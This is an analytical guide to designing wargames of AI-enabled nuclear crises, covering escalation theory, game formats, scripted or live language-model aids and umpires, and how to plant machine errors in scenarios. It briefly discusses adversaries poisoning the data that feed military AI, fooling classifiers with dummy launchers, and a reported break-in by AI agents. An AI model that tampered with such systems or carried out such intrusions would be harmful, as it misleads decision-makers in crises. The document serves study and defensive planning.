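# Designing wargames of AI-enabled crises: machine misperception, uncertain attribution and short decision times

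## What a crisis wargame is and where AI enters a crisis

A crisis wargame is a structured exercise in which players make decisions in an invented confrontation and face the consequences. Governments and research institutes run these games to study situations they cannot try out in reality, especially nuclear crises. As armed forces adopt artificial intelligence (AI), game designers have begun to include it in their scenarios. The AI in these games is software that sorts warnings, drafts options or picks targets, and it may be wrong in ways its users cannot see.

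Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) ran one such game for the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, and describe it in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*. (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications.) The participants played national security advisers in a crisis among four fictional countries. AI took on more of the work from round to round. It first merged streams of data, then gave advice based on the merged data, and the next round added attacks on the advice system. The advisers kept asking how they could be certain that nobody had poisoned the data, meaning tampered with it to make the software reach a false result. They worried most where everything ran through a single system.

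That scene already contains most of the parts of a game. The advisers are the players, and the scenario is the invented world around them, with its countries, their forces and their quarrel. A machine's recommendation is an inject, a piece of information or an event that the organisers give to players during the game. A move is whatever the players do in reply, such as putting bombers on alert or telephoning the other capital. The ground truth is what has really happened in the scenario, which the organisers know and the players don't. The advisers are right to be suspicious if the organisers have decided that an enemy poisoned the data, but if the data are clean, the same suspicion makes them reject a good warning. Unless the organisers write down the ground truth, nobody can work out afterwards whether the suspicion was justified.

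Adjudication means deciding the results of the players' moves, by rules, an umpire or software. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* treats it as essential: players must make decisions, face an obstacle and then respond to the consequences of those decisions. The obstacle can be a live opponent, scripted events (injects) or conflicting information. Players must find the results believable, or they stop taking their decisions seriously. After the last move, the organisers hold a debrief, in which they can disclose the ground truth and ask the players what they believed at each point and why they acted as they did.

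### Games that teach, explore and test

Some wargames are run to teach their players. An officer who has to decide how to respond to a doubtful warning learns from the experience, even if nobody records the result. NATO Allied Command Transformation calls these learning games and classes nearly all others as "analytic", a category that covers two distinct activities.

An exploratory game is for problems that nobody yet understands well enough to state as a hypothesis. It often produces decisions that the designers had not thought of, and players often must make these before the game can go on, according to the US Army War College's *USAWC Wargame Handbook* (2015). In the game run by Wehsener and colleagues, for example, some players proposed signaling to the adversary that their AI systems were still at the research stage. Players might never have proposed this if they had been given a fixed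 menu of options.

From here on, "analytic game" has a narrower meaning: a game played many times under controlled conditions to test a hypothesis. Rautenbach (2025) calls this method experimental wargaming in *Play to prevent*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network. The organisers simplify the rules, vary one thing (such as whether the players have AI advice) and compare dozens or even hundreds of plays. Under UK government guidance on research games, organisers should write down their hypotheses or expectations and confirm that a game can address the question.

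NATO Allied Command Transformation warns in its handbook that no two wargames are alike, because they depend on human decisions, and that a wargame by itself neither predicts likely outcomes nor lends itself to quantitative analysis. Rautenbach's answer is to simplify the game, but a game that a hundred groups can play in the same way leaves out much of what makes a real crisis confusing. An exploratory game should therefore come first, to find out which decisions matter, followed by an analytic one to test what changes them.

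### Crisis stability and the waiting rule

CISSM, the University of Maryland's centre for security studies, describes a crisis as a point between peace and war at which opponents threaten each other and change their alert levels while diplomats keep talking. Crisis stability means that neither side has a pressing reason to strike first. American and Soviet experts of the Cold War generally understood it as "first strike stability". Hermann, writing on Soviet-American relations, defined it more broadly, as mutual confidence that both sides still have very strong disincentives to start a major attack, even under provocation. The broader definition suits games about AI, in which a crisis may begin with a drone or malicious code.

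A small calculation makes "pressing reason" precise. In this example, one side values peace at 0, striking first at −60 and being struck first at −100. (These figures, like those in the table below, are invented for illustration.) Striking first is terrible because the victim will hit back with whatever survives, but being struck first is worse. If p is this side's estimate of the probability that the other is about to attack, the expected value of waiting is −100p and the value of striking is −60. The side therefore prefers to wait when −100p > −60, or when p is below 0.6.

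The rule goes back to Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called the threshold the "critical risk". Write W for the value of no war, F for striking first and S for being struck first. Waiting is better as long as (1 − p)W + pS > F, and solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = (W − F) / (W − S)

| Situation | No war (W) | Strike first (F) | Struck first (S) | Threshold p* |
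|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0 | −60 | −100 | 0.6 |
| Own forces become easier to destroy | 0 | −60 | −150 | 0.4 |
| A first strike promises to disarm the enemy | 0 | −30 | −100 | 0.3 |
| The standoff itself has become costly | −20 | −60 | −100 | 0.5 |

In this model, war can therefore start because a side's estimate p rises or because its threshold falls to meet p. A false alarm that lifts p from 0.2 to 0.5 leaves a side with the starting values waiting. The same alarm leads it to attack if its forces are so exposed that being struck first would be worth −150 to it. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to station unprotected, slow-reacting missiles in Europe. Because a Soviet surprise attack could destroy them, they would do little to deter one. But they would make being struck first much worse for Moscow, and so lower the Soviet threshold. With a low threshold, he wrote, a strike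 could look rational even on ambiguous signs "of the sort generated periodically by any warning system".

He also knew the rule was crude. It has only two options, and "wait" covers everything from a telephone call to a naval blockade. It assumes that governments calculate, while real ones may act on impulse, coordinate badly or have subordinates who act without authority. It also treats p as a measured quantity. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined what happens when each side knows that the other is making the same calculation. If my fear makes me more likely to strike, you have more reason to fear me, which gives me more reason to fear you, and a small initial probability can multiply.

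First-strike advantage may also be getting too much attention. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) constructed games that were completely stable even though striking first was better than being struck. In his analysis, this advantage is one of several factors and does not destabilise a crisis by itself. RAND's *Understanding Escalation* goes further and holds that escalatory risk is a matter of perception that no single number can capture. The 0.6 figure is most useful to a game designer as a prompt for asking players for their p during play and finding out whether they behave as if they had a threshold at all.

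The rule also leaves out time, so it cannot account for the value of waiting ten minutes for a second sensor to report. And it assumes that a side knows who would attack it.

### Escalation that nobody wanted

Most crises that go wrong would escalate in steps rather than jump from peace to a first strike. Inadvertent escalation is a rise in violence caused by deliberate acts whose effect on the other side nobody intended or foresaw. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), as summarized by Small Wars Journal, distinguishes it from deliberate and accidental escalation. A missile that goes off because of a fault is an accident, whereas a commander who moves missile batteries forward to protect a city, and so convinces the enemy that an attack is coming, has escalated inadvertently. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022) urges commanders to ask whether an enemy might see hostile intent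 in a choice the commanders regard as defensive. It cites Robert Jervis's 1968 finding that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are.

In July 1961, with Soviet pressure on West Berlin at its height, President Kennedy read a memo in which Thomas Schelling recommended that nuclear weapons, if used, should convey a message about risk and resolve, with destruction of the target incidental. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, points out that the Soviets might have mistaken such a strike for the start of a full-scale attack. Schelling was also a founder of the theory of stability, and Gavin's larger point is that he and the United States pursued stability and coercion at once, though the two often conflict. Players in a crisis game also pursue both. Some deliberately raise the danger to make the other side back down, and a designer who scores every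 such move as a mistake misunderstands its purpose.

Unwanted wars are rare, according to *Wars Are Not Accidents*, an article from the MIT Center for International Studies that CNAS (2024) also published. It gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American policymakers held back after Soviet troops shot down a US spy plane. Leaders often look for a way to de-escalate, and a wargame that gives its players no means of doing so will produce escalation whatever the AI does.

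### Where AI enters

There are six places at which AI can affect a crisis, and the public evidence for them is uneven.

Warning has been automated the longest. Automated systems have long gathered and analysed data from radars and satellites, and the United States requires two independent systems to agree before it concludes that a nuclear attack is under way. In 2023, Wehsener and colleagues could not establish how large a part machine learning already played in warning. Later sources disagree about how quickly AI is being adopted. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a rapid integration of AI into nuclear and nuclear-related systems. Scharre and Depp, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), report that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. SIPRI covers many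 states and includes systems that are only nuclear-related, which may account for part of the difference.

The use of AI in intelligence summaries is better documented. Scharre and Depp write that the Pentagon has used AI in recent operations, most notably to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. Wehsener and colleagues note that the analyst or minister who receives the output often sees nothing else and cannot tell which data went into it. Language models can also hallucinate, producing fluent but unfounded statements, which *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists among the possible failures of AI decision aids. False material can also reach leaders through the public. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025), a Swedish body that studies catastrophic risks, mentions a wave of AI-generated content during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May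 2025.

Decision support is software that gives people assessments, forecasts or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. The planning work in Iran is an example, but Scharre and Depp do not describe what the software recommended or whether anyone followed it. SIPRI (2025) warned that an opaque recommendation could bias a leader towards acting. People may also follow a machine despite contrary evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. So far, both effects are hypotheses about crises, and good ones to explore in an analytic game.

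Reports on the use of AI in targeting are the most disturbing and among the least verified. Israel used a system called Lavender to generate lists of targets in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said that human checks took as little as 20 seconds per target. Rautenbach, who retells their account, calls it largely unverified but treats Israel's use of the system as known.

Discussions of autonomous weapons easily confuse fact with forecast. Missile defence interceptors that can fire without a human in the loop already exist, but many other uncrewed systems have a remote human pilot. CNA, an American research organisation, reviewed real operations in *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* and found that uncrewed systems can increase the potential for inadvertent escalation and create new ways to act covertly or with less chance of attribution. Those findings concern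 the absence of a crew, so they apply only partly to decisions made by machines. A "flash war", in which automated forces escalate a conflict before anyone can stop them, is still speculation; CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists it among the risks that analysts expect. The support for it comes from wargames, such as one that RAND reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

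In cyber operations, AI can be used to attack or defend, or it can be the target. Scharre and Depp mention work on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks. Wehsener and colleagues were more concerned with an enemy corrupting the data that feed an opponent's AI. This is the most awkward of the six to include in a scenario, because a successful attack of that kind looks like an ordinary software error to the victim.

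AI can change both terms of the waiting rule even if it never controls a nuclear launch. In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, and Rautenbach also expects the final say to stay mostly with humans. But a bad summary or a false alarm changes p, and autonomous systems that could hunt down submarines or mobile missiles would change the threshold. SIPRI's June 2025 paper identifies this threat to retaliatory forces as a danger to stability, even when the AI has no connection to nuclear weapons. Ordinary weapons already pose some of this threat. The Global Challenges Foundation reports that a Ukrainian attack in June 2025 damaged more than 40 Russian strategic bombers.

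### Why people ask for these games

Rautenbach argues for experimental games because crises between nuclear powers are rare, the AI systems in question are secret or not yet built, and nobody can run an experiment on a real head of government. He writes that much of what is taken as knowledge about AI and escalation rests on theory and historical analogy, and that games can at least supply observations of people under pressure. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, has run games on AI and escalation for several years. Her scenario is set in May 2026, and she says in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* that it lately feels "a little bit less like science fiction".

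*Midway to Milliseconds* (2026), an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls on Congress to fund a crisis simulation centre within the US Department of War. It predicts that AI will shorten decision times, speed up misperception and blur attribution, but cites no sources for these predictions. It also argues that interwar gaming foresaw nearly every aspect of the war against Japan, a much stronger claim than NATO Allied Command Transformation would make for any wargame. Designers will find more use in its complaints that Pentagon games are hard to replicate and that the central archive is full of half-documented exercises.

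ARI lists the three stresses together, but if a scenario combines them all, the organisers cannot tell from the record of play which one led to the players' decision. Suppose the AI reports an attack that has not happened, nobody can tell who caused a simultaneous power failure, and the players have six minutes to respond. If they strike, they may have believed the machine, blamed the wrong state for the power failure, or doubted both but run out of time to check. Each explanation would call for a different remedy: a better display, a better forensic procedure, or a slower chain of command.

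The stresses also affect different parts of the decision. Misperception changes the players' estimate p but not the facts. Uncertain attribution leaves them unsure whose attack they are estimating and whom a reply would hit. A short deadline doesn't necessarily change what they believe, but it prevents them from finding out more before acting. The designer also has to prepare each stress differently. Misperception requires a gap between the display and ground truth, uncertain attribution requires a trail of incomplete evidence, and a short deadline requires a clock. With each stress either on or off, a scenario has eight possible versions. A designer can start with only four, the version with no stress and the three with one stress each, and use them as a baseline for the combinations. The designer still needs to run the combinations because the stresses may well make each other worse. For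 example, a false alarm that any staff would catch in an hour may go unnoticed if they have only six minutes.

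## Choosing the question, the sides, the role of the AI and the umpire

The question a game is meant to answer determines most of its form. For example, if the question is what officials would overlook with an AI warning system, the game should be exploratory, with a small group of players who know the real procedures, freedom to propose any move, and a good note-taker. The result is a list of surprises, with the players' reasons.

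The question "Does a confidence score change choices?" calls for an analytic game. All groups see the same report of a missile launch, but half also see "confidence: 87 per cent" beside it. In an invented example, 30 per cent of groups would put their bombers on alert without the score and 50 per cent would with it. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, the organisers need about 93 groups in each condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 per cent significance level. With five people to a group, that means 930 players. If the true difference is ten percentage points instead of twenty, each condition needs about 356 groups.

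Few wargames come near this. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, write that most of the self-described analytic games they reviewed had not adequately quantified statistical significance or run enough control baselines. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, think the ambition is a mistake. All three teach in the War Gaming Department of the US Naval War College, and they compare the demand for data-driven wargames to criticising a historian for not using regression analysis. They are probably right about the games they describe, in which teams write orders for whole forces and experts argue over the results, because nobody will run 186 of those. But their objection is much weaker for a test of a confidence score, because the score fits on one screen and the test takes twenty minutes.

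### What each choice of format costs

Using real countries reduces the briefing players need. Players who hear "Pakistan" already know about its army, its neighbours and its weapons, and the decision feels serious. But the designer has less control over what players believe, since an officer who once served in the region and a lawyer who did not will bring different assumptions to the game. Officials may also have to stay silent about what they know of a real warning system. With fictional countries, all players start with the same knowledge, but they have to learn about the countries and may care less about losing them.

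Language models are another reason to invent country names. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' foreign-policy recommendations depended on which state was acting, and an evaluation in which models generally favoured Western nations and disfavoured Russia. Invented names remove only part of this problem. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the CIA ran with In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies. The countries had fictionalised names, but one player asked the AI assistant about Ukraine and it gave advice about Ukraine.

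The number of sides matters even more for a game about escalation. In a one-sided game, the players face a situation but no opponent. Such a game is enough to study how a staff handles a doubtful warning, but it cannot produce inadvertent escalation, because nobody is there to misread what the players do. A two-sided game can produce it, but its plays soon diverge too much to compare. If each side picks one of five options in each of three moves, 15,625 different histories are possible. In a 1.5-sided game, such as CSIS's games on AI and crisis decisions, people play one side and the other follows a script that they do not know. The same three moves then allow only 125 histories, but the scriptwriter has decided in advance how the adversary will interpret each move. Such a game can measure whether the players disperse their missiles, but it cannot show whether a real adversary would have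 taken the dispersal for an attack.

A language model can play the adversary instead. Wolfe (2026), in *Playing the Adversary*, evaluates one in a NATO crisis game set in the Arctic and observes that AI adversaries have received far less attention than AI decision aids. A model can respond to moves that a script doesn't cover, but the designer loses the script's repeatability. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that a model would be a good substitute for people, because even one that mirrored human decisions in a wargame would not capture how weird people are.

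A fixed menu of moves makes choices easy to count and compare, but it also builds in the designer's assumptions. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), two invented nations, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource, and each round both choose a level of pressure from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). Levels up to 5 are diplomatic and economic, 6 to 8 are conventional military operations, and 9 publicly arms the nuclear weapons. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, so Beta cannot retaliate, and a launch wins the game. This simplification does no harm when testing whether the language of the prompt changes a model's choice, which is the experiment's purpose, because Alpha's position is the same in every language. The experiment would be a poor guide to how often anyone launches, since under its rules Alpha loses nothing by launching.

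Free moves avoid this, but someone has to decide what each move causes and classify it after the game. It can be unclear, for example, whether putting bombers on alert while telephoning the other capital to explain counts as escalation. One compromise is to have players first write down what they want to do in their own words and then mark the closest option on a menu. The designer can compare the two to see what the menu lacks.

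Objectives can also bias a game, though less obviously. If the organisers tell players to "recover the island by Friday", a peaceful stalemate becomes a failure. Under the waiting rule, penalising the standoff in this way lowers the threshold for striking first, even before any AI appears in the game. Language models may react the same way. In League and Dawson's few runs, the models found ways out of the crisis until one side received the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its terms. Letting players choose their own objectives avoids this pressure, but the organisers then have to ask them what they were trying to achieve.

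The effects of these choices are also hard to separate. League and Dawson saw less escalation than an earlier study had found, but their game differed from it in at least two ways, with no specified goals and no menu. They cannot tell which of the two mattered. A designer who wants to learn about the AI should therefore keep the format the same in every version of the scenario, including the baseline without stress.

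### Four worlds and no crisis

A detailed scenario is not necessarily a crisis game. *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) reports that more than 60 senior officials, technical experts and civil-society representatives met in Washington on 10 April 2025 to work through four possible futures. The designers built these from two uncertainties: how far states will integrate AI into nuclear command systems, and what norms and agreements will govern it.

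| World | AI in nuclear command | Norms and agreements |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stability Zone | Deeply embedded; humans keep launch authority | A declaration by most nuclear-armed states |
| AI Arms Race | Rapid, including software that updates target lists in real time | None |
| Human-Controlled Stability | Support tasks only, such as logistics and maintenance | Shared restraint that is hard to verify |
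| Asymmetric Instability | The United States and China cautious; Russia, Pakistan and North Korea aggressive | Nothing enforceable |

Combining two uncertainties with two values each would normally include a world with little AI and no norms. The institute replaced that world with one in which states go separate ways. This is arguably more interesting, but comparing worlds then involves changing several things at once. The backstories differ too. The AI Stability Zone came about after AI hallucinations nearly led to nuclear use, while Human-Controlled Stability follows false-flag drone attacks, in which the attacker posed as somebody else.

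A bigger obstacle to using the worlds as a test is that their authors decided the result in advance. Two of the names contain the word "stability", and the text describes Human-Controlled Stability as "relatively stable". Discussion can't show whether restraint stabilises a world that was written as stable. The institute doesn't claim that it can. It warns readers not to view the scenarios as fact and says their purpose is to generate discussion.

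The participants had 18 questions to work through. They were to describe their world in a sentence, name the eight to ten decisions or events before 2030 that would lead to it, and consider how AI affects threat detection and the time to respond. These tasks all involve explaining a world. The material doesn't assign participants roles, orders to issue or deadlines. Nothing has happened yet, participants have no hidden facts to misjudge, and no adversary responds to them.

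To make a crisis out of one of these worlds, a designer has to add a person with a decision to make, a time limit, an event and its hidden cause. In an invented example set in the AI Arms Race, it is 2:10 in the morning when targeting software adds a rival's convoy to the list of nuclear targets, labelling it as mobile missile launchers. The duty general has fifteen minutes to approve or reject the change. The convoy is actually a column of fire engines. The background world is useful here because the general can learn from it whether the rival probably runs similar software and whether the two governments have agreed on any way to check. A designer could run the scenario with and without an international agreement to see whether the general's decision changes, as long as the two briefings are otherwise identical.

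The Institute for Security and Technology also urged its participants not to "fight the scenario", a common request in such exercises. It acknowledged that time and classification had limited the descriptions and asked people to suspend disbelief "within reason". Without such a request, a room of 60 experts can spend the morning debating whether Pakistan would really act as described instead of discussing the consequences. The organisers still invited some criticism by asking which applications of AI were missing from the scenario.

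A player's objection to the scenario can be a finding. If an officer says that no commander would act on this recommendation without a second sensor, the officer may be describing how the real system would stop the crisis. Telling players to play along would keep that safeguard out of the game's record. In a game about unreliable machines, it is also hard to tell whether a player doubts the scenario or the AI. A player who says "that can't be right, the display must be wrong" may be refusing to play, or may be the only person who has noticed the false alarm. It is better to tell players to accept the game's world but question every report in it. The organisers can collect remaining objections on paper and read them at the debrief.

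### Script, person or live model

Players also need an AI whose output they can doubt. The designer can represent it with scripted output, a hidden person who answers as if they were the machine, or a live model.

| Representation | Realism | Repeatability | Control over its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted output | Good until players ask something that the script does not cover | Complete | Complete |
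| Person playing the machine | Good in short exchanges; slow replies may give the person away | Moderate; operators differ in skill | Good, apart from slips |
| Live model | High for a chat assistant; uncertain for a secret military system | Low; the same question can get a new answer | Low; unplanned errors join the planned ones |

A script shows every group the same false alarm in the same minute, as an analytic game requires, but it fails when a player asks for an explanation it doesn't contain. How soon that happens depends on the players. Players in the Snow Globe game used their assistants for six kinds of task, including getting oriented, looking up facts, comparing courses of action and drafting recommendations. Only one of the six players, the most practised at writing prompts, asked the assistant for its sources and reasoning. A designer can therefore prepare answers to the likely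 questions, such as which sensors contributed, how old the data are and what else might explain the signal, and have the display return "no further information" to all others.

A hidden person playing the AI can defend a false alarm against questions that nobody foresaw. Researchers who study how people use computers call this a "Wizard of Oz" setup. Its main danger is that an operator who knows the truth will hint at it, by hedging or by answering too carefully. The organisers can prevent this by giving the operator only the data that the machine would have had, with the error already in them, so that the operator defends the wrong conclusion in good faith. The machine's speed is harder to imitate, because nobody can type a page of analysis in four seconds. In a game with a six-minute clock, that delay changes the decision.

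A live model handles both problems, and players like it. In the April 2025 Snow Globe game, each of the six players worked with an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and was assigned a character, such as "Pacifist", "Aggressor" or "Tactician". The players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average. Three-quarters said that the assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered, and all respondents agreed that it "seemed accurate". With six players, three-quarters must mean three out of four, so two players apparently did not answer. The agreement that the assistant "seemed accurate" reflects trust, because players in an invented world have little to check an answer against.

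Brennan and colleagues regard hallucination as an advantage in wargames because the model has to invent plausible details about fictional countries. This is reasonable for a training game or an open exploration, but harmful in a game about machine misperception. If the organisers plant one false report and the assistant, unprompted, adds that the adversary's submarines have left port, the players now hold two false beliefs, only one of which the organisers planned. Unless someone reads the chat logs, the organisers will attribute the players' decision to the wrong error.

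The choice of model matters as well. In tests before the game, the small model Mistral 7B often drifted towards diplomatic negotiation even when its assigned character called for something else, and the larger GPT-3.5 did so less. Some answers in the April game exceeded 1,000 words, and the players' behaviour suggested that they often disliked long ones. A player who spends three of six minutes reading an answer has lost half the decision time. An organiser who wants to use a live model in an analytic game can generate its answers beforehand, pick one set and show it to every group as a script.

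### The umpire

Some games need no umpire. According to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), decision games, whose choices only feed a discussion, often have no adjudication or have outcomes fixed in advance, as in a "choose your own adventure" story. The confidence-score game is one of these, since it ends when the group has chosen. If moves change the game world, someone must decide how. When objectivity matters, organisers can give this task to a neutral team, called a white cell.

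*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) takes three methods of adjudication from a US Naval War College handbook. In rigid adjudication, fixed rules and data determine the result. In free adjudication, the umpires decide it using their professional judgement. In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules produce a result and the lead umpire may change it. Kriegsspiel, the ancestor of modern wargames, used tables and dice to resolve moves in the 1820s. By the 1870s, many umpires had switched to judgement because the tables were too slow.

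Umpires can use tables of odds to decide the outcomes of physical events. The Naval War College brings experts together before its games to agree on the odds for common engagements, such as a submarine meeting a mine. No table gives the odds that a foreign president will take a bomber alert for a bluff, and rulings of that kind usually matter most in a crisis game. For example, two groups might both move missile batteries forward to protect a city. If one umpire decides that the adversary sees a defensive step and the other decides that it sees preparations for attack, the first game will be recorded as a calm crisis and the second as a war, even though both groups made the same move.

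Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming scholar whose work Epstein discusses, concludes that umpires are the dominant players in a game, not impartial controllers, and that organisers should analyse their behaviour as they would any other player's. An umpire who expects AI to cause escalation can easily make it happen in the game. CNA describes a related fault, the "hand wave", in which events in a game break its own rules because the umpires have not kept track of their assumptions. For example, a destroyed radar might work again two moves later and give the players a warning they should not have received.

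The remedies are long established and easy to apply. Umpires write down the assumptions behind each ruling and take turns in the role. To judge probabilities, the game designer Tom Mouat has every participant estimate the odds independently and reveal them simultaneously, so that nobody follows the senior officer in the room. In groups of fewer than about twenty, the organisers use the median and record the spread. In a crisis game, the white cell can also write down before play how the adversary will interpret the ten or so most likely moves.

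### Software as umpire

Compton and colleagues prefer human umpires because players can question their reasoning and get them to change a ruling. They argue that people often accept a model's ruling without question. This is automation bias among the organisers, and it may be what the game is supposed to study. They also expect players to stop thinking about the adversary and start trying to "beat the machine". They argue from long experience and do not report an experiment.

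Epstein does report one, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It used 378 player actions from nine plays of a scripted exercise about the July 2026 break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Players estimate each action's chance of success, and the umpire turns that estimate into a target that the roll of a 20-sided die plus a modifier must reach. Epstein kept every die roll and replaced only the umpire.

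In one case, the player claimed a 60 per cent chance of success. The exercise's fixed rules set the target at 9 and added 2 to the roll, which made the chance 70 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was free to set its own terms, set the target at 12 and added nothing, which made the chance 45 per cent. A roll of 10 would therefore succeed under the fixed rules but fail under Gemini's terms. The fixed rules aren't neutral either, because their modifier is the number of arguments for the action minus the number against, as listed in the player's own submission. On average, the rules raised the chance of success from the 58.5 per cent that players claimed to 74.3 per cent.

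Epstein then reran the same models on the same actions. Under free adjudication, Gemini changed 13.5 per cent of the outcomes and Anthropic's Opus 5 changed 15.9 per cent. When the models had to start from the rulebook's number and could adjust it only within limits, the figures fell to 6.1 and 2.9 per cent. Replacing one model with the other added only about three percentage points to this noise, and nine games are too few to be sure even of that. The amount of freedom a model has in adjudicating therefore matters more than which model is used.

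A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but organisers would not notice this from the totals, because the reversals mostly cancelled out and the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. In 1,511 individual rulings, no panel member reported a confidence low enough to count as "not sure", and disagreement within the panel did not show which rulings were fragile.

This matters more when a conclusion rests on few rulings. One of the exercise's findings rested on 190 rulings and survived nearly every change of umpire, while another rested on 15 and changed whenever Epstein ran a model a second time. Crisis games are closer to the second case, because the rest of the game may follow from a single ruling, such as whether the adversary believes a reassuring telephone call. The experiment covers only one exercise, from Epstein's own project, and has no correct answers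 to compare rulings against, so it measures an umpire's consistency but not its accuracy.

Other tests examine whether software can keep track of a changing world. *World Agent* (2026) had eight language models translate the events of a continuing story into changes in an explicit record of the world. Scores fell as the researchers removed ready-made structure, and every model was weakest at checking what had caused what. This weakness is especially serious in a crisis game about uncertain attribution, where the causal links between events are the ground truth. A software umpire may correctly record that a power station has failed and that fighter jets have taken off, but lose track of whether the jets took off because of the failure.

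NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway found more basic faults in Frontlines of Rasputitsa, a three-phase experiment it held on 28 November 2025 and described in *From Strategy to Code* (2025). In the first phase, AI played a complete wargame alone and produced a coherent story with "critical procedural failures", which someone reading only the story might not have noticed. In the second, people played with support from the AI, which was good at teaching the rules but weak at carrying them out accurately. For the third, the designers rewrote the rules in a structured format, and compliance and the clarity of rulings improved significantly, though the centre gives no figures.

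That improvement fits the pattern in Epstein's results and *World Agent* that the software does better when it has less to make up. The centre concludes only that AI can help designers and facilitators "when properly structured". The Snow Globe team goes further, claiming that its software can respond to any move, write new injects to suit what the players have done, and play many fully automated games to look for possible outcomes. These abilities are useful in an exploratory game, where a surprising event is welcome and a person can discard a silly one. But the evidence comes from the system's builders and one game with six players, and the builders did not test whether its rulings were consistent.

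Speed is the most believable benefit. At the US Army War College, strict rules and laborious adjudication had crowded out the learning in some teaching games. According to War Room (2026), the college's online journal, a few seminars then tried a simpler exercise in which language models sped up the rulings. More elaborate software can slow adjudication down. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, describe Global 21, a Naval War College game with over 700 participants and nine 20-hour days. Detailed simulations helped umpires work out which ships had been found and tracked. But the simulations needed more computers, specialists and space, and they suited a turn-based game badly because they required almost continuous adjudication. Two of these authors had also written the warning about too much technology. That warning is compatible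 with using simulations to track ships, because sensor coverage is mostly a matter of physics, where they had always thought simulation useful.

Defense One (2025) argues that using AI is relatively sound where people can cross-check the results, as with many runs of a familiar game on a well-understood topic. People can't do this for a crisis between states with AI-enabled forces, since there is no record of such crises to check against. They can check the game's bookkeeping, so software can keep the clock, track which forces are where and which messages have arrived, and look up the agreed odds of an interception. People should decide how the adversary interprets a move, and write down why. If the organisers let a model propose that ruling, they should ask it twice before the players hear the answer.

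## Building a machine's misperception into the scenario

A warning goes through several programs before a person decides what to do about it. In the running example, whose states and figures are invented, State A watches the missile bases of its rival, State B. A satellite photographs a base. A classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, labels the activity there "routine" or "strike preparations". Other software combines this label with radar tracks and intercepted radio traffic into one assessment, and a language model shortens the assessment to a paragraph, which an adviser reads. An error can occur at any step, but the players usually see only the paragraph.

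### From the sensor to the reader

The first step can go wrong even when the sensor works. In October 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the warning system reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. Satellites that look for the heat of rocket engines have a similar problem. US Senators Hart and Goldwater explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that other sources in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat, and that the system must be sensitive enough to miss no launch. Lowering its sensitivity would reduce false alarms but increase missed events. A missed event is harder to use in a game than a false alarm, because a quiet screen gives the players nothing to discuss unless they have some other reason to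 doubt it, such as a traveller's report of empty missile garages.

The classifier can then mislabel a good signal. On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon tracked a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and the system registered it as a missile from a submarine, according to the National Security Archive. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four real missiles from the Kuril Islands to train its troops, and one appeared to be heading for the United States, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor.

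An opponent can also cause a wrong label deliberately. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes workshops at which experts disagreed about whether AI could find a rival's hidden missile launchers. One group held that most machine-learning techniques are inherently open to manipulation, so a state could always learn to hide from them. Deception takes the designer more preparation than the other errors because the scenario has to account for the opponent's intent. If State B sets out dummy launchers, the ground truth has to include why it wants State A to overcount and what it will do if State A looks more closely.

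The later steps can distort information that was correct when it arrived. The combining software may use an old position or count one observation twice, and the summary may drop a "possibly". Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, a commentary, describes a hypothetical chain of such faults. One AI assistant summarises a missile strike that exists only in an exercise, a second turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The exercise label gets lost, and an officer receives three consistent reports of a strike that never happened. The commentary reports no known case of this, but a designer can use the chain in a wargame almost unchanged.

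The table gives one invented inject for each error.

| Error | What has really happened | What the screen shows | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Fuel lorries have arrived for a yearly inspection | "Strike preparations detected" | Records of last year's inspection |
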